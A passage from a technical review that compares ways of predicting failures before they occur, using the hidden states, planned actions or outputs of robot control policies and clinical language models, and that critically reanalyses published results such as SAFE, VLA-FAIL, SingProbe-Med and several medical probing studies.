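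The benefit of temporal-difference training depends on the policy and the network. On unseen tasks, using it instead of an ordinary loss raised the LSTM's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.83 for π0 and from 0.57 to 0.68 on the real Franka arm. It lowered the LSTM's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.65 for OpenVLA and from 0.68 to 0.64 for UniVLA, another open policy. An MLP did worse with temporal-difference training in all six comparisons.

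The gain is more consistent when the goal is an accurate probability. The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The LSTM's Brier score on unseen tasks improved in five of six comparisons. On the real arm, it fell from 0.29 to 0.22. Exactly half of those rollouts failed, so always predicting 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the original LSTM.

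*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* still uses one label per rollout but doesn't apply it to every step. Its main loss compares only the highest score in a failed rollout with the highest score in a successful one, and demands a gap of at least m between them:

max(0, m − highest score in the failure + highest score in the success)

With m = 1, a peak score of 0.8 in the failed rollout and 0.4 in the successful one give a loss of 0.6. Training can reduce this loss by raising the failed rollout's peak, wherever it occurs, or by lowering the successful rollout's peak. A second loss finds the sharpest rise in the score within a failed rollout and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. The second loss is nearly useless alone, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.6, because the sharpest rise isn't informative until the first loss has shaped the scores.

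The detector's balanced accuracy was about 19 points higher than that of the same network trained on uniform labels, for both OpenVLA and π0. On a real xArm robot running π0.5, the detector scored 0.91 and 0.97 on unseen tasks from two task sets, while *SAFE*'s MLP scored 0.80 and 0.88. On VLABench, a harder simulated benchmark, the detector scored 0.71 on unseen tasks and nearest neighbours scored 0.70.

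Podolinsky and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about labels. They mark every step before the failure as positive, including the early normal ones, and discard everything afterwards because they reason that hidden states from after a failure don't help predict one. On LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark with over 200 tasks, the other labelling schemes they tried reduced early detection.

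The two papers measure different things, which may explain the disagreement. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* mainly measures whether the verdict on a rollout was right. Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the failure. They plot the share of failures caught against the false-alarm rate, up to 40%, and report the area under the curve as a percentage of the maximum. Alarms unrelated to the outcome would score about 20. When the test tasks required a skill absent from training, their probe scored 39 and *SAFE*'s LSTM scored 30. On a real robot with one unseen task at a time, the scores were 26 and 25, so neither gave much early warning.

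Using Gemini to label the time and type of failure cost about one cent per failed rollout. The robot time needed to produce the failures costs far more.

### VLA-FAIL, a detector that needs no failures

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid that expense by training on no failures at all. They take the demonstrations that were used to adapt the policy to its task, run them through the policy once, and record the normal range of its final-layer hidden states. During a rollout, the failure score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from that range:

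d² = (h − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (h − μ)

μ is the average hidden state over the demonstrations. The covariance matrix Σ measures how much each number in the hidden state varies and which numbers tend to vary together. The term λI adds a tiny constant that keeps the matrix invertible.

In an invented example, a hidden state has two numbers, with averages 2 and 3. Each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. For a hidden state that deviates from the averages by a and b, the formula becomes

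d² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

if one ignores λ. The hidden state (3, 4) deviates by 1 and 1, which gives d² = 0.4/0.36, or about 1.1. The hidden state (3, 2) deviates by 1 and −1, which gives d² = 3.6/0.36 = 10. Both lie equally far from the average in a straight line, but the second breaks the usual pattern and gets a score nine times as high.

The policies in this study have one final-layer hidden state for each movement in the chunk. Seligmann and colleagues compute a separate μ and Σ for each position in the chunk and use the largest distance. They suspect that movements further in the future, which are harder to predict, involve different hidden states. Keeping the positions separate made a large difference on some tasks. In a toy-kitchen task with X-VLA, one of the two policies tested, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.67 to 1.00. This area summarises precision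 over all levels of sensitivity, and for a random score it would equal the share of rollouts that fail.

Many current policies use flow matching, which creates a further problem. Such a policy starts from random noise and refines it over several steps into a chunk of movements. Its hidden states therefore depend on the noise as well as the camera images, and the same scene can produce quite different hidden states. Seligmann and colleagues draw one noise sample, reuse it every time, and take the hidden states from the first refinement step. The policy's normal input at that step is pure noise whatever the scene, so the fixed sample is never unusual. This requires an extra pass, which can run in parallel with normal planning. For π0.5 and a different novelty detector, replacing these hidden states with noisy ones from all refinement steps cut the area under the precision-recall curve from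 0.73 to 0.49. Performance can still depend on which fixed sample is drawn. In the kitchen task with π0.5, the distance score's area had a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.82 across three draws.

### Checking whether successive plans agree

The other half of VLA-FAIL compares the policy's successive plans rather than its hidden states. If a policy plans 20 movements and carries out 10 before planning again, the last 10 movements of the old plan cover the same period as the first 10 of the new one. VLA-FAIL takes the average gap between the two plans' hand positions over that period and divides it by the range of the planned motion. If the old plan put the hand at 10, 12 and 14 cm and the new one puts it at 10, 11 and 12 cm, the average gap is 1 cm and the new plan spans 2 cm, so the score is 0.5. The same gap during a 20 cm sweep would score only 0.05. Because a policy may have good reason to change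 its plan once, VLA-FAIL smooths the score heavily, giving each new value a weight of 0.1 and the previous smoothed score a weight of 0.9. It raises an alarm when either the smoothed score or the hidden-state distance passes its threshold.

Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on six real tasks. Most runs used normal set-ups, and the rest used altered ones, such as blocks in new colours. The next table shows results for π0.5, with thresholds set from 20 successful rollouts per task.

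| Task | Failures caught by plan check | Failures caught by hidden-state distance | Failures caught by either | False alarms among successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two small blocks | 82% | 3% | 82% | 14% |
| Put red cubes in a drawer | 50% | 61% | 69% | 33% |
| Toy kitchen, several stages | 89% | 1% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack two T-shaped objects | 35% | 53% | 66% | 0% |
| Put the named cup in a mixer | 17% | 24% | 33% | 0% |

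The table omits the sixth task, stacking cups, because its published π0.5 figures are identical to those for X-VLA, evidently by mistake. With only 20 calibration rollouts, one unusual success can raise a threshold so high that the detector rarely triggers. This probably happened to the distance score in the block and kitchen tasks. The false-alarm rate of zero with the T-shaped objects is based on about a dozen successful rollouts.

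The plan check works best when a failing robot makes quick, jerky movements, but smoothing tends to make it late. The distance score does better when the robot repeats the same failed attempt or falls back on default movements that don't fit the scene. Both can miss a robot that calmly stops or ignores its instruction, since its plans are consistent and its hidden states look normal. The mixer task, where the instruction names the cup, had the highest rate of missed failures, at two in three.

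The distance score's weakness is only partly due to thresholds. With π0.5, the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over all six tasks, was 0.83 for the plan check alone, 0.72 for the distance alone and 0.77 for the two together. Adding the hidden-state distance to the plan check made the ranking of rollouts worse on average. With X-VLA, the area was about 0.94 for the plan check, with or without the distance.

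Hidden states contribute more to detection speed, which Seligmann and colleagues measure with their own metric. They scale each rollout to a length of 1 and record when the alarm came in each failed rollout, using 1 if it never came. For example, two failures detected at 0.2 and 0.5 and one missed failure average 0.57. They calculate this average and the precision at every threshold, keep the thresholds with the best trade-offs, and take the area under the curve of detection time against precision, where a lower area is better. The area starts at the precision of a detector that always triggers, which equals the failure rate. A detector that never gives a useful alarm therefore scores 0.71 on a task where the robot succeeds 71% of the time and 0.21 where it succeeds 21% of the time, so scores are comparable only within a task. Because the metric counts time from the start of the rollout,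 it doesn't show whether an alarm came before the failure became unavoidable.

LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that alters the usual LIBERO scenes, provided about 2,400 rollouts in each of four groups of tasks. With X-VLA, supplementing the plan check with the distance improved the timing metric from 0.27 to 0.18 but lowered the precision-recall area from 0.96 to 0.94. With π0.5, it improved neither measure. At fixed thresholds, the distance alone caught every X-VLA failure but only 20 to 44% of π0.5's. The X-VLA result needs some caution because the combination reportedly caught only 74 to 99% of failures, yet an alarm that goes off when either check does can't catch fewer than the distance alone at the same threshold.

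The detector lengthens a planning step for π0.5 from 77 to 78 milliseconds. Preparing it takes about an hour and requires access to the demonstrations. The plan check also needs overlapping chunks, which rules out policies like OpenVLA that output one movement at a time.

### Reading parts of the network with a known meaning

All these detectors produce a number without an explanation. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla tried to predict π0.5's failures on LIBERO from quantities a person can interpret. They trained probes to recover the direction of the next movement and the state of the gripper from the network that generates movements, then used summaries of the probes' outputs over a rollout to predict failure. They also summarised the attention weights, which determine how much the policy draws on each part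 of the image.

The confidence of the direction probe was the strongest signal, which suggests that a policy heading for failure has a less definite direction in its hidden states. The attention summaries also helped, and the gripper probes were weaker. To test whether direction matters, Yang and Mokalla repeated the procedure with probes trained on random labels and found that the signal depended on meaningful labels. They also compared their signals with a simple distance from the average successful rollout. Since their summaries cover whole rollouts, the results don't show that the signal appears early enough for a warning.

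### Choosing between trained probes and distances

Training a probe requires examples of failures, and on real hardware each one takes time and can break something. *SAFE*'s real-robot dataset included 390 failures. A trained probe also doesn't transfer easily to a new policy. *SAFE* had to train separate detectors for two versions of π0 in SimplerEnv because their hidden states were not comparable. A probe may also miss kinds of failure absent from its training data.

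A distance score avoids these drawbacks, but it measures how unfamiliar a situation is rather than how likely the robot is to fail. A robot may handle a new mug well or drop one it has picked up a hundred times. The VLA-FAIL tests only partly separate unfamiliarity from failure. Between a quarter and a half of the real π0.5 rollouts used altered set-ups, and most of those rollouts failed, so a score that only recognised altered scenes would have appeared to predict failure well.

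Distance scores do worse on new tasks. In the SimplerEnv test, the AUROC of Mahalanobis scoring fell from 0.88 on seen tasks to 0.53 on unseen ones. On the early-detection measure of Podolinsky and colleagues, its score fell from 71 on seen tasks to 16 on tasks that required a new skill, which is worse than guessing. Both versions used stored failures as well as successes, so adding failures to a distance score doesn't fix the problem. Nearest-neighbour scoring with straight-line distances also needed 3 gigabytes of stored examples and 369 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor, nearly as long as the robot takes to carry out a chunk.

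Seligmann and colleagues did not compare VLA-FAIL with *SAFE*, so the choice between them must rest on indirect evidence. For a robot that repeats a few known tasks, the plan check is a sensible start, since it needs no examples of failure and often did better alone than combined with the distance. The distance is worth adding if it catches extra failures on that policy, as it did for π0.5 with the drawer and the T-shaped objects. A robot that constantly receives new tasks needs a trained probe more, and its operators can build the training set by saving the hidden states and outcome of every rollout from the first day.

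## Building a predictor from a clinical language model's hidden states

A predictor can read a clinical language model's hidden states before or during the model's answer. If it reads them after the model has processed the patient's message but before the model generates any text, the system can still withhold the answer. During the answer, each new token produces new hidden states, so the failure score can rise or fall as the text grows, much as a robot's score does during a rollout.

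### Reading the message before the answer begins

The most striking clinical result so far concerns the first moment. Basu and colleagues collected 400 short cases, of which 200 were written by a physician and 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged that 144 of the cases contained a hazard that called for action and that the other 256 were harmless.

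Qwen 2.5 7B received each case with instructions to help a care coordinator by naming any hazard and recommending what to do. A program counted a case as flagged if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Qwen flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and 40 of the 256 harmless cases.

For each of Qwen's 28 layers, the team averaged the hidden states over all the input tokens and fitted a linear probe to predict the physicians' verdicts. They trained each probe on four-fifths of the cases and tested it on the rest, rotating the fifths so that every case was tested once. The probe on layer 23 did best, with an AUROC of 0.982.

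Basu and colleagues report a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, which they get by subtracting the 45% sensitivity of Qwen's replies from the probe's 98% AUROC. That difference is meaningless because sensitivity depends on a threshold and AUROC covers all thresholds. For yes-or-no verdicts, the AUROC is the average of the share of hazards flagged and the share of harmless cases left alone. For Qwen's replies that is (0.45 + 0.84)/2, or 0.65, so the gap in AUROC is about 0.33. This comparison still favours the probe, since yes-or-no verdicts can't rank cases within the flagged or unflagged group. When Yamin and colleagues asked models for a probability, the stated probabilities alone ranked triage cases with AUROCs of at least 0.95.

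The count of 65 is also too low. Replies often said something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", probably because the instructions mentioned a care coordinator, and that wording matched none of the search phrases. A better search raised the count to 105 of 144, so about half of the 79 supposed misses were warnings that used different wording. Also, 21 of the hazards concerned privacy, where a good reply might never mention a doctor or an ambulance.

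### What the hazard probe may have picked up

At layer 0, where Qwen has done almost no processing, the AUROC was already 0.964. Averaging the hidden states at that layer produces little more than a summary of the words in the message. Deeper layers raised the AUROC by less than 0.02. A classifier that only counts words might have done nearly as well, but the study doesn't include one.

The wording of a case can also reveal its source. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A score based only on whether the physician wrote the case would therefore have an AUROC of 0.83. Basu and colleagues don't report probe results for each source separately. But an AUROC of 0.982 means that about 680 of the 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a harmless case are in the wrong order. Even if all of those pairs came from the physician's own cases, the AUROC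 within that group would still be about 0.92. The probe must therefore be detecting more than the source. However, the physician knew which cases were hazards when writing them, and may have worded them differently from the harmless ones.

For the real messages, the same arithmetic guarantees only that the AUROC is at least about 0.70. At the usual threshold, the probe on layer 23 got 15 of the 400 cases wrong, and the published results don't rule out that these 15 include all 12 real hazards. Anyone planning to use such a probe on patients' messages would first want to know how many of the 12 it missed.

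### Predicting the error instead of the danger

The study came closest to predicting failures when the team compared the hazards that Qwen flagged with those it missed. They averaged the layer 23 hidden states over the 65 flagged hazards, subtracted the average over the 79 missed ones, and scored each case by how far its hidden state lay along the resulting direction. The score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.814 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.89).

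If this result held up, it would provide a useful warning before Qwen writes its first word, but there are good reasons to doubt it. The paper describes cross-validation for the hazard probe but not for this direction. With 3,584 numbers per case and only 144 cases, a direction computed and tested on the same cases can separate even random groups to some extent. In about half of the "missed" cases, Qwen did give a warning but the phrase search overlooked it, so the direction may partly predict how Qwen words its advice. The comparison also leaves out the 40 harmless cases that Qwen wrongly flagged.

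Exam questions allow a more direct test because they come with an answer key. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained probes on 8,000 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, to predict when a Qwen3 model would answer wrongly. An ordinary linear probe on the finished answer had an AUROC of 0.51 for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), 0.70 for one with 8 billion and 0.74 for one with 32 billion.

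Their own method inserts a few extra vectors into the model's input and trains them together with the probe to make the hidden states easier to read, while the model's weights stay frozen. This raised the AUROC for the largest model from 0.74 to 0.84. Across nine combinations of model and question set, three of them medical, the new probe applied before the answer outperformed the ordinary probe applied after it in eight. The method requires a second pass through the model, because the extra vectors change its hidden states and the normal answer has to come from the unchanged input. Medical training data also seem necessary, since neither kind of probe scored above 0.53 on MedQA after training only on trivia and arithmetic.

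*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) reports weaker results with Llama-3.1-8B on the same exam questions. A probe on the finished answer had an AUROC of 0.72 on held-out answers from the training collection, but only 0.61 on the 1,273 test questions. Liu attributes most of the drop to the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words and was higher for the training answers. If that is right, developers should collect their training answers with the same settings they will use in the clinic.

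A predictor with an AUROC of 0.61 misses many errors. When Liu withheld the 40% of test answers with the worst scores, accuracy rose from about 67% on all answers to 72% on the rest. By those figures, about half of the wrong answers were not withheld.

### Trying to correct the answer from inside

If a direction in the hidden states separates caught hazards from missed ones, pushing the hidden states along it, which is called steering, might turn misses into catches. At every step of the answer, the system adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the hidden state at one layer.

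Basu and colleagues tried this and several related methods. One used a sparse autoencoder to find features linked to hazards and held the top 20 at the level typical of caught hazards. Another used a different model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
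| Qwen, caught-minus-missed direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, caught-minus-missed direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, similar direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts turned off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
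| Steerling-8B, random concepts turned off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

In the best result, the push corrected 24% of the misses and lost 6% of the correct detections. The team ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10. At strength 5, a random push corrected 3 misses and lost 9 detections, so the choice of direction probably matters. But the results cover only cases with hazards, and a push that made Qwen report hazards more often in every case would score just as well. Some of the corrections may also be only changes in wording that the phrase search counted as detections.

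The row of zeros is harder to interpret. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but a programming error that kept the edit from taking effect would produce the same zeros. Clamping random features also changed nothing. With Steerling-8B, turning off the hazard concepts worked best, the opposite of what its design would suggest, and turning off random concepts worked about as well.

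Liu checked for a programming error by using the same code to steer refusals, which worked. None of 29 steering set-ups reliably improved exam answers. Pushing the hidden state along the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones in general lowered accuracy by 12 points. That direction seems to overlap with the computation that produces the answer, so pushing along it disturbs that computation too. A small trained network that adjusts the hidden state differently in each case did slightly better, correcting 140 answers but making 104 right ones wrong. For now, a probe is more useful for deciding which answers a person should check, as Basu and colleagues also recommend.

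### Scoring the answer while the model writes it

A probe that reads the hidden states before the answer begins can't predict every error, because a language model usually chooses each token at random according to its probabilities. The same question can get a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next, even though the hidden states before the first word are identical in both. In Liu's data, 31% of the wrong answers were to questions that the model got right in at least six of ten runs.

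Once those answers were complete, a probe distinguished wrong runs from right runs of the same questions with 81.5% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Part of this accuracy may come from length, because longer answers to these questions were more often wrong. Liu also reports that this kind of error could be distinguished from other errors with 54.4% accuracy before the answer, where chance was 50%, and 71.6% after it, where chance was 66.7%. The margin over chance therefore rose only from 4.4 to 4.9 percentage points.

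The most complete system for reading a model's hidden states while it writes a medical answer comes from the Chinese technology company Ant Group. *SingProbe Technical Report* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) first describes a general monitor, SingProbe. At every token, a small network takes the hidden states from three layers and outputs several scores, including one for unsafe content and one for made-up statements. Monitoring slows the model by less than 0.5%.

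Most of SingProbe's training data has one label per response, so the harmless opening of a bad response is also labeled "bad", as happens with whole-rollout labels for robots. The training loss therefore gives more weight to tokens that the probe already scores as risky, which reduces the effect of the harmless opening. In a good response, this weighting makes training focus on lowering the highest scores. Early in training, when all the scores are similar, the weights stay nearly equal so that random differences don't grow.

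Cui and colleagues tested whether the unsafe-content score can predict harm before it appears, using a method much like Rogers and colleagues' replays with a simulated robot. They took 500 openings of responses that were still harmless, recorded the score at the last token of each, and had the model continue each opening eight times. About 2% of the continuations became unsafe in the group with the lowest scores, compared with 43% in the group with the highest. This shows that the score can predict harm before it appears, though part of the difference may reflect how dangerous the user's request was. The requests had no medical focus.

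### SingProbe-Med's four signals

SingProbe-Med is the medical version, built for AntAngelMed, a medical language model with 100 billion parameters. It computes four scores from the hidden states at every token:

- Eligibility (E) is high when the text so far makes a claim with clinical consequences, such as a dose or a choice of drug.
- Global risk (G) estimates whether the answer as a whole is heading towards a harmful conclusion.
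- Future risk (F) estimates whether a recognisable error will appear within the next 32 tokens.
- Error boundary (B) marks the first token at which the text contains a recognisable error.

The system intervenes when E passes its threshold and G is above a high threshold. If G is above only a lower threshold, F or B must also be above its own threshold.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5 for E, 0.8 and 0.5 for G, and 0.7 for F and B (all invented for this example), and an answer about a child's fever has reached the words "you can give". If E is 0.9, G is 0.6 and F is 0.75, the system intervenes, because moderate overall risk combined with a high chance of an imminent error is enough. If F and B were both 0.3, it would wait. The rule avoids acting on a brief spike in F or B when the rest of the answer looks safe.

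An intervention changes how the model picks its next tokens. Beforehand, the developers train a second version of the model to imitate medical errors, such as wrong doses and drugs that are unsafe for a particular group of patients. Both versions then score the possible next tokens, and the system combines the scores:

new score = (1 + α) × normal score − α × score from the error-prone version

These are raw scores, which the model then converts into probabilities. In an invented example, the answer has reached "take one tablet every" and the candidates are "two" and "six" hours. The normal version scores them 3.0 and 2.5, and the error-prone version scores them 4.0 and 1.5. With α = 2, the new score is 9.0 − 8.0 = 1.0 for "two" and 7.5 − 3.0 = 4.5 for "six", so "six" now scores higher. Only the normal version's 50 or 100 most likely tokens are eligible, which keeps the text sensible but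 prevents the correction from supplying a word that the normal version scored very low.

### How many medical errors SingProbe-Med catches and repairs

On held-out medical answers, global risk alone separated harmful from acceptable answers with an AUROC of 0.828. Counting global risk only where eligibility was high raised the AUROC to 0.853. Cui and colleagues set thresholds on separate data to keep false alarms below three limits.

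| Limit on false alarms | Harmful answers caught | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| 5% | 32.4% | 67.6% |
| 1% | 12.0% | 88.0% |

The report also gives precisions of 92 to 97%. Judging by these same figures, about 70% of the answers in the test set were harmful, which is a large part of why the precisions are so high.

When the system intervened on a harmful answer, 55% of its first interventions came at or before the token at which the error became recognisable. This figure includes interventions at that exact token, so the share that gave any advance warning is smaller.

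To measure repair, the study compared each answer with a second answer to the same question, written with the interventions switched on. Of the answers that originally contained an error, 12.6% became safe, 12.4% became uncertain, and 75% still contained an error. Of the originally safe answers, 1.8% got worse. Limiting each intervention to 64 tokens gave nearly the same results, with 11.7% of the answers with errors becoming safe and 2.5% of the safe answers getting worse.

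These repairs required a looser alarm than any in the table. The report gives each repair rate both for all answers and for only those where the system intervened, and the ratio implies that it intervened on about 83% of the erroneous answers and 27% of the safe ones. It would presumably have repaired fewer errors at a false-alarm limit of 10%. If the timing figure comes from the same setting, only about 45% of all errors had an alarm by the time they appeared.

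At these rates, the system would repair fewer answers than it turned from safe to doubtful or wrong if fewer than about 13% of the original answers contained an error. The evaluation also doesn't compare the system with a random disturbance of the same size. In the triage experiment of Basu and colleagues, a random disturbance "corrected" 7 of 79 misses, so some of SingProbe-Med's repairs may come more from generating a second answer than from the error-prone model.

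Selective intervention protects the model's other abilities. With the correction always on, AntAngelMed's average score on two mathematics contests fell from 67 to 60. SingProbe-Med never intervened on those problems, so the score didn't change. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, it intervened in 4.7% of cases. Selective intervention also saves time. Running both versions of the model throughout raised the average response time from 37 to 61 seconds, while a 64-token intervention would raise it to an estimated 39 seconds.

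### Putting hidden states into words

A clinician can't tell from a score of 0.8 what is wrong. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) used a tool that turns hidden states into short English descriptions. Its makers trained two models together, one to describe a hidden state in words and the other to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone, so the description has to preserve information about the hidden state. Another language model then checked the descriptions and, separately, the answer for signs of trouble, without seeing the patient's record.

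The team deliberately caused errors in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. In one test, the model summarised 50 hospital discharge letters and left out the patients' diagnoses. The descriptions exposed the omission in 49 of 50 cases, and the answers exposed it in 2. In a second version of this test, the counts were 45 and 1. At most 2 in 50 unaltered text cases produced a false alarm.

Covert drug recommendations were harder to catch. In one version, the descriptions exposed 39 of 50 cases and the answers exposed 12. In another, the model recommended the drug every time, but the descriptions exposed 7 cases and the answers exposed none. Llama-3.3-70B showed the same contrast. Its descriptions exposed at least 49 of 50 omissions in both versions, but in the harder drug test they flagged 6 of 50 cases, the same rate as for unaltered cases.

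The omission results look better than they would in a hospital, where a reviewer can compare the summary with the letter and notice that the tumour is missing. Two physicians who also had to judge the answers without the record flagged almost none of the omissions. The checking model's instructions also listed the kinds of tampering in the experiment. Because someone caused these errors on purpose, the hidden states may contain traces of the tampering that an ordinary oversight by the model wouldn't leave.

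The method can't yet warn anyone while the model is writing its answer. Hauke and colleagues let the model finish, ran the whole text through it again, and generated a description for every token of the answer. A system using this method could still hold back a bad summary before a doctor reads it, but the method takes far more computation than a linear probe.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows the same confusion between danger and error. The team gave Gemma 20 plainly unethical medical requests, and it refused 14 and carried out 6. While the model was still reading, the descriptions expressed concern about 11 of the 14 requests it later refused, all 6 it carried out, and none of 20 harmless questions. The early signal therefore identified unethical requests very well but did not indicate whether the model would carry them out. Signs of a refusal distinguished the refused requests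 from the others only after the model had begun its answer.

### Errors that may leave no internal trace

Suppose regulators halve the maximum dose of a drug after a model's training ends. The model will recommend the old dose, and its hidden states will look much as they do when it recommends a correct one, because nothing inside the network conflicts with the answer. A probe might still learn that the model often answers questions about this drug incorrectly, but only if the probe's training labels reflect the new limit.

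If a model was trained on little text about a rare disease, it may give several answers roughly equal probability, and a probe can detect that uncertainty. A probe cannot detect an error when the model's internal states look the same as they do for a routine answer.

The results in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) fit this explanation. Ashok and May probed Llama-3.1-8B after it had processed a multiple-choice question and before it wrote its reasoning. The probes could often predict which option the model would eventually choose, but they did little better than chance at predicting whether that option would be wrong. Ashok and May suspect that predicting errors would have required information that the model did not have. The same may be true of Mrykhin and Malykh's smallest model. If it mostly guesses on medical questions, its correct answers are largely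 luck, and its hidden states contain no information about whether a guess will be correct.

It is uncertain how common such errors are in medicine. Liu had a language model sort the wrong exam answers by cause, and it attributed 21.5% to missing or false knowledge and another 34.5% to faulty reasoning from correct facts. Two clinical students who sorted a sample agreed only moderately on the categories, so these percentages are rough. Some questions in the first group also got correct answers in other runs, so the knowledge wasn't always entirely absent.

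Models that interpret images have a similar limit. *MedProb* (2026) trained probes to answer questions about medical images directly from a model's hidden states. In one case, the model correctly described a lobed shape with the colour of cartilage, but its written reasoning ended in a disease that wasn't there. A probe at layer 16 gave the right answer. Such a disagreement could serve as an alarm, but comparing the two answers would give no warning when both are wrong. *MedProb* attributes those cases to errors in the model's perception of the image. That goes a little far, since a linear probe can also miss information that is present in a more complicated form.

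Retrieving current guidelines or checking a drug database can catch some errors that a probe can't, because both bring in facts from outside the model. Neither helps with an allergy that the patient never mentioned and that isn't in any record.

### Radiology reports and patient records

Radiology was an early clinical use of these probes. *ReXTrust* (2024) trained a small attention network on the hidden states of a model that writes radiology reports. The network scores each finding separately, so a radiologist could see which sentence to check against the image instead of distrusting the whole report.

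A probe that predicts errors in radiology reports has to outperform a simple baseline, the length of the response. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays and found that response length alone predicted made-up findings with an AUROC of up to 0.908. Longer reports have more room for such findings. A probe trained on hidden states could easily learn to estimate length and appear to detect errors, much as a robot's failure detector can learn to count steps.

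Mistakes are more serious when an agent works with patient records, because it can place an order as well as recommend one. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested language models as monitors for such agents, using 300 tasks written by physicians and a test server holding the records of 100 anonymised patients. The monitors read the proposed orders but had no access to the agent's hidden states. The server acknowledged each order without saving it, so the monitors assessed orders that had not been carried out, as a real monitor would have to.

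The nearest evidence on hidden states comes from agents outside medicine. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) detected failed runs, including some on airline tasks, with an AUROC of 0.787, which fell to 0.679 after a correction for length. In the same paper, a distance score that used no failure labels did better than a trained probe, which might appeal to hospitals that have few recorded failures. The score would still need testing on clinical agents, whose normal behaviour may vary widely between patients.

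None of these studies tested a probe prospectively with patients, and no such trial appears to exist. Their cases came from exam questions, invented vignettes, stored images and old records. The 200 Medicaid messages that Basu and colleagues used are the closest to everyday practice, and they contained 12 hazards.

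## Comparing hidden states with signals available from outside the model

Only someone with a model's weights can read its hidden states. Researchers could probe π0.5 and Qwen because their weights are public, and Ant Group built SingProbe-Med for one of its own models. A hospital that rents a hosted model gets only the text of each answer and sometimes the token probabilities. A probe also needs retraining whenever the model changes. Probing hidden states is worth the extra work only if it reveals failures that planned movements, camera images, output probabilities or repeated answers don't.

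### Predicting failure from the planned movements

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, predict a robot's failures from two numbers that anyone can compute from its action chunks. The first is the disagreement between successive plans, which VLA-FAIL also checks. ActProbe measures it as the mean squared difference over the H − H′ movements that the old and new chunks share:

disagreement = Σ ‖a_old − a_new‖² / ((H − H′) · D)

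Each movement a is a list of D numbers, and the sum covers the shared movements. The second number is the magnitude of the new chunk, where the sum covers all H movements:

magnitude = √(Σ ‖a_new‖²)

In an invented example, each chunk has H = 4 movements of one number each, and the robot carries out H′ = 2 before planning again. The last two movements of the old plan are 1 and 2, and the new plan is 1, −2, −2, 0. The disagreement is (0² + 4²)/2 = 8, and the magnitude is √(1 + 4 + 4 + 0) = 3. A high magnitude often means an oversized correction.

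A small LSTM estimates the probability of failure at every planning step from the two numbers, the fraction of the time limit that has elapsed, and an encoding of the task description. Huang, Li and colleagues trained this LSTM and *SAFE* on the same 50 rollouts per task, then computed AUROCs from only the first quarter of each rollout. RoboCasa is a simulated benchmark of household tasks.

| Policy and test | ActProbe, unseen tasks | *SAFE* MLP, unseen tasks | ActProbe, seen tasks | *SAFE* MLP, seen tasks |
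|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, single-stage | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, multi-stage | – | – | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

ActProbe's advantage comes almost entirely from unseen tasks. On seen tasks the averages are nearly equal, and *SAFE* did better for OpenVLA and for π0.5 on single-stage tasks, where all four versions of *SAFE* in the comparison beat ActProbe.

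The nine-point lead on unseen tasks probably overstates the value of the two movement signals, because ActProbe also relies heavily on the task description. In a separate test on five groups of GR00T tasks, its AUROC averaged 0.77 with the description and 0.67 without it, while *SAFE*'s MLP averaged 0.66. With a description from the wrong group, ActProbe fell to 0.57. The clock may also help ActProbe tell failures from successes, because a failure that runs to the time limit has a longer "first quarter" than a success that ends early. None of the published ablations removes the clock. Huang, Li and colleagues also ran every detector themselves, used *SAFE*'s default settings, and chose two signals partly because larger sets did worse on unseen tasks in the same benchmarks.

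A simpler detector in the same comparison avoids most of these objections. It measures only the disagreement between overlapping plans and is not trained on failures. On unseen tasks, it averaged 0.68 across the three policies that output chunks, compared with 0.64 for *SAFE*'s MLP. For a robot with a new task, checking whether its plans agree seems to work at least as well as probing hidden states.

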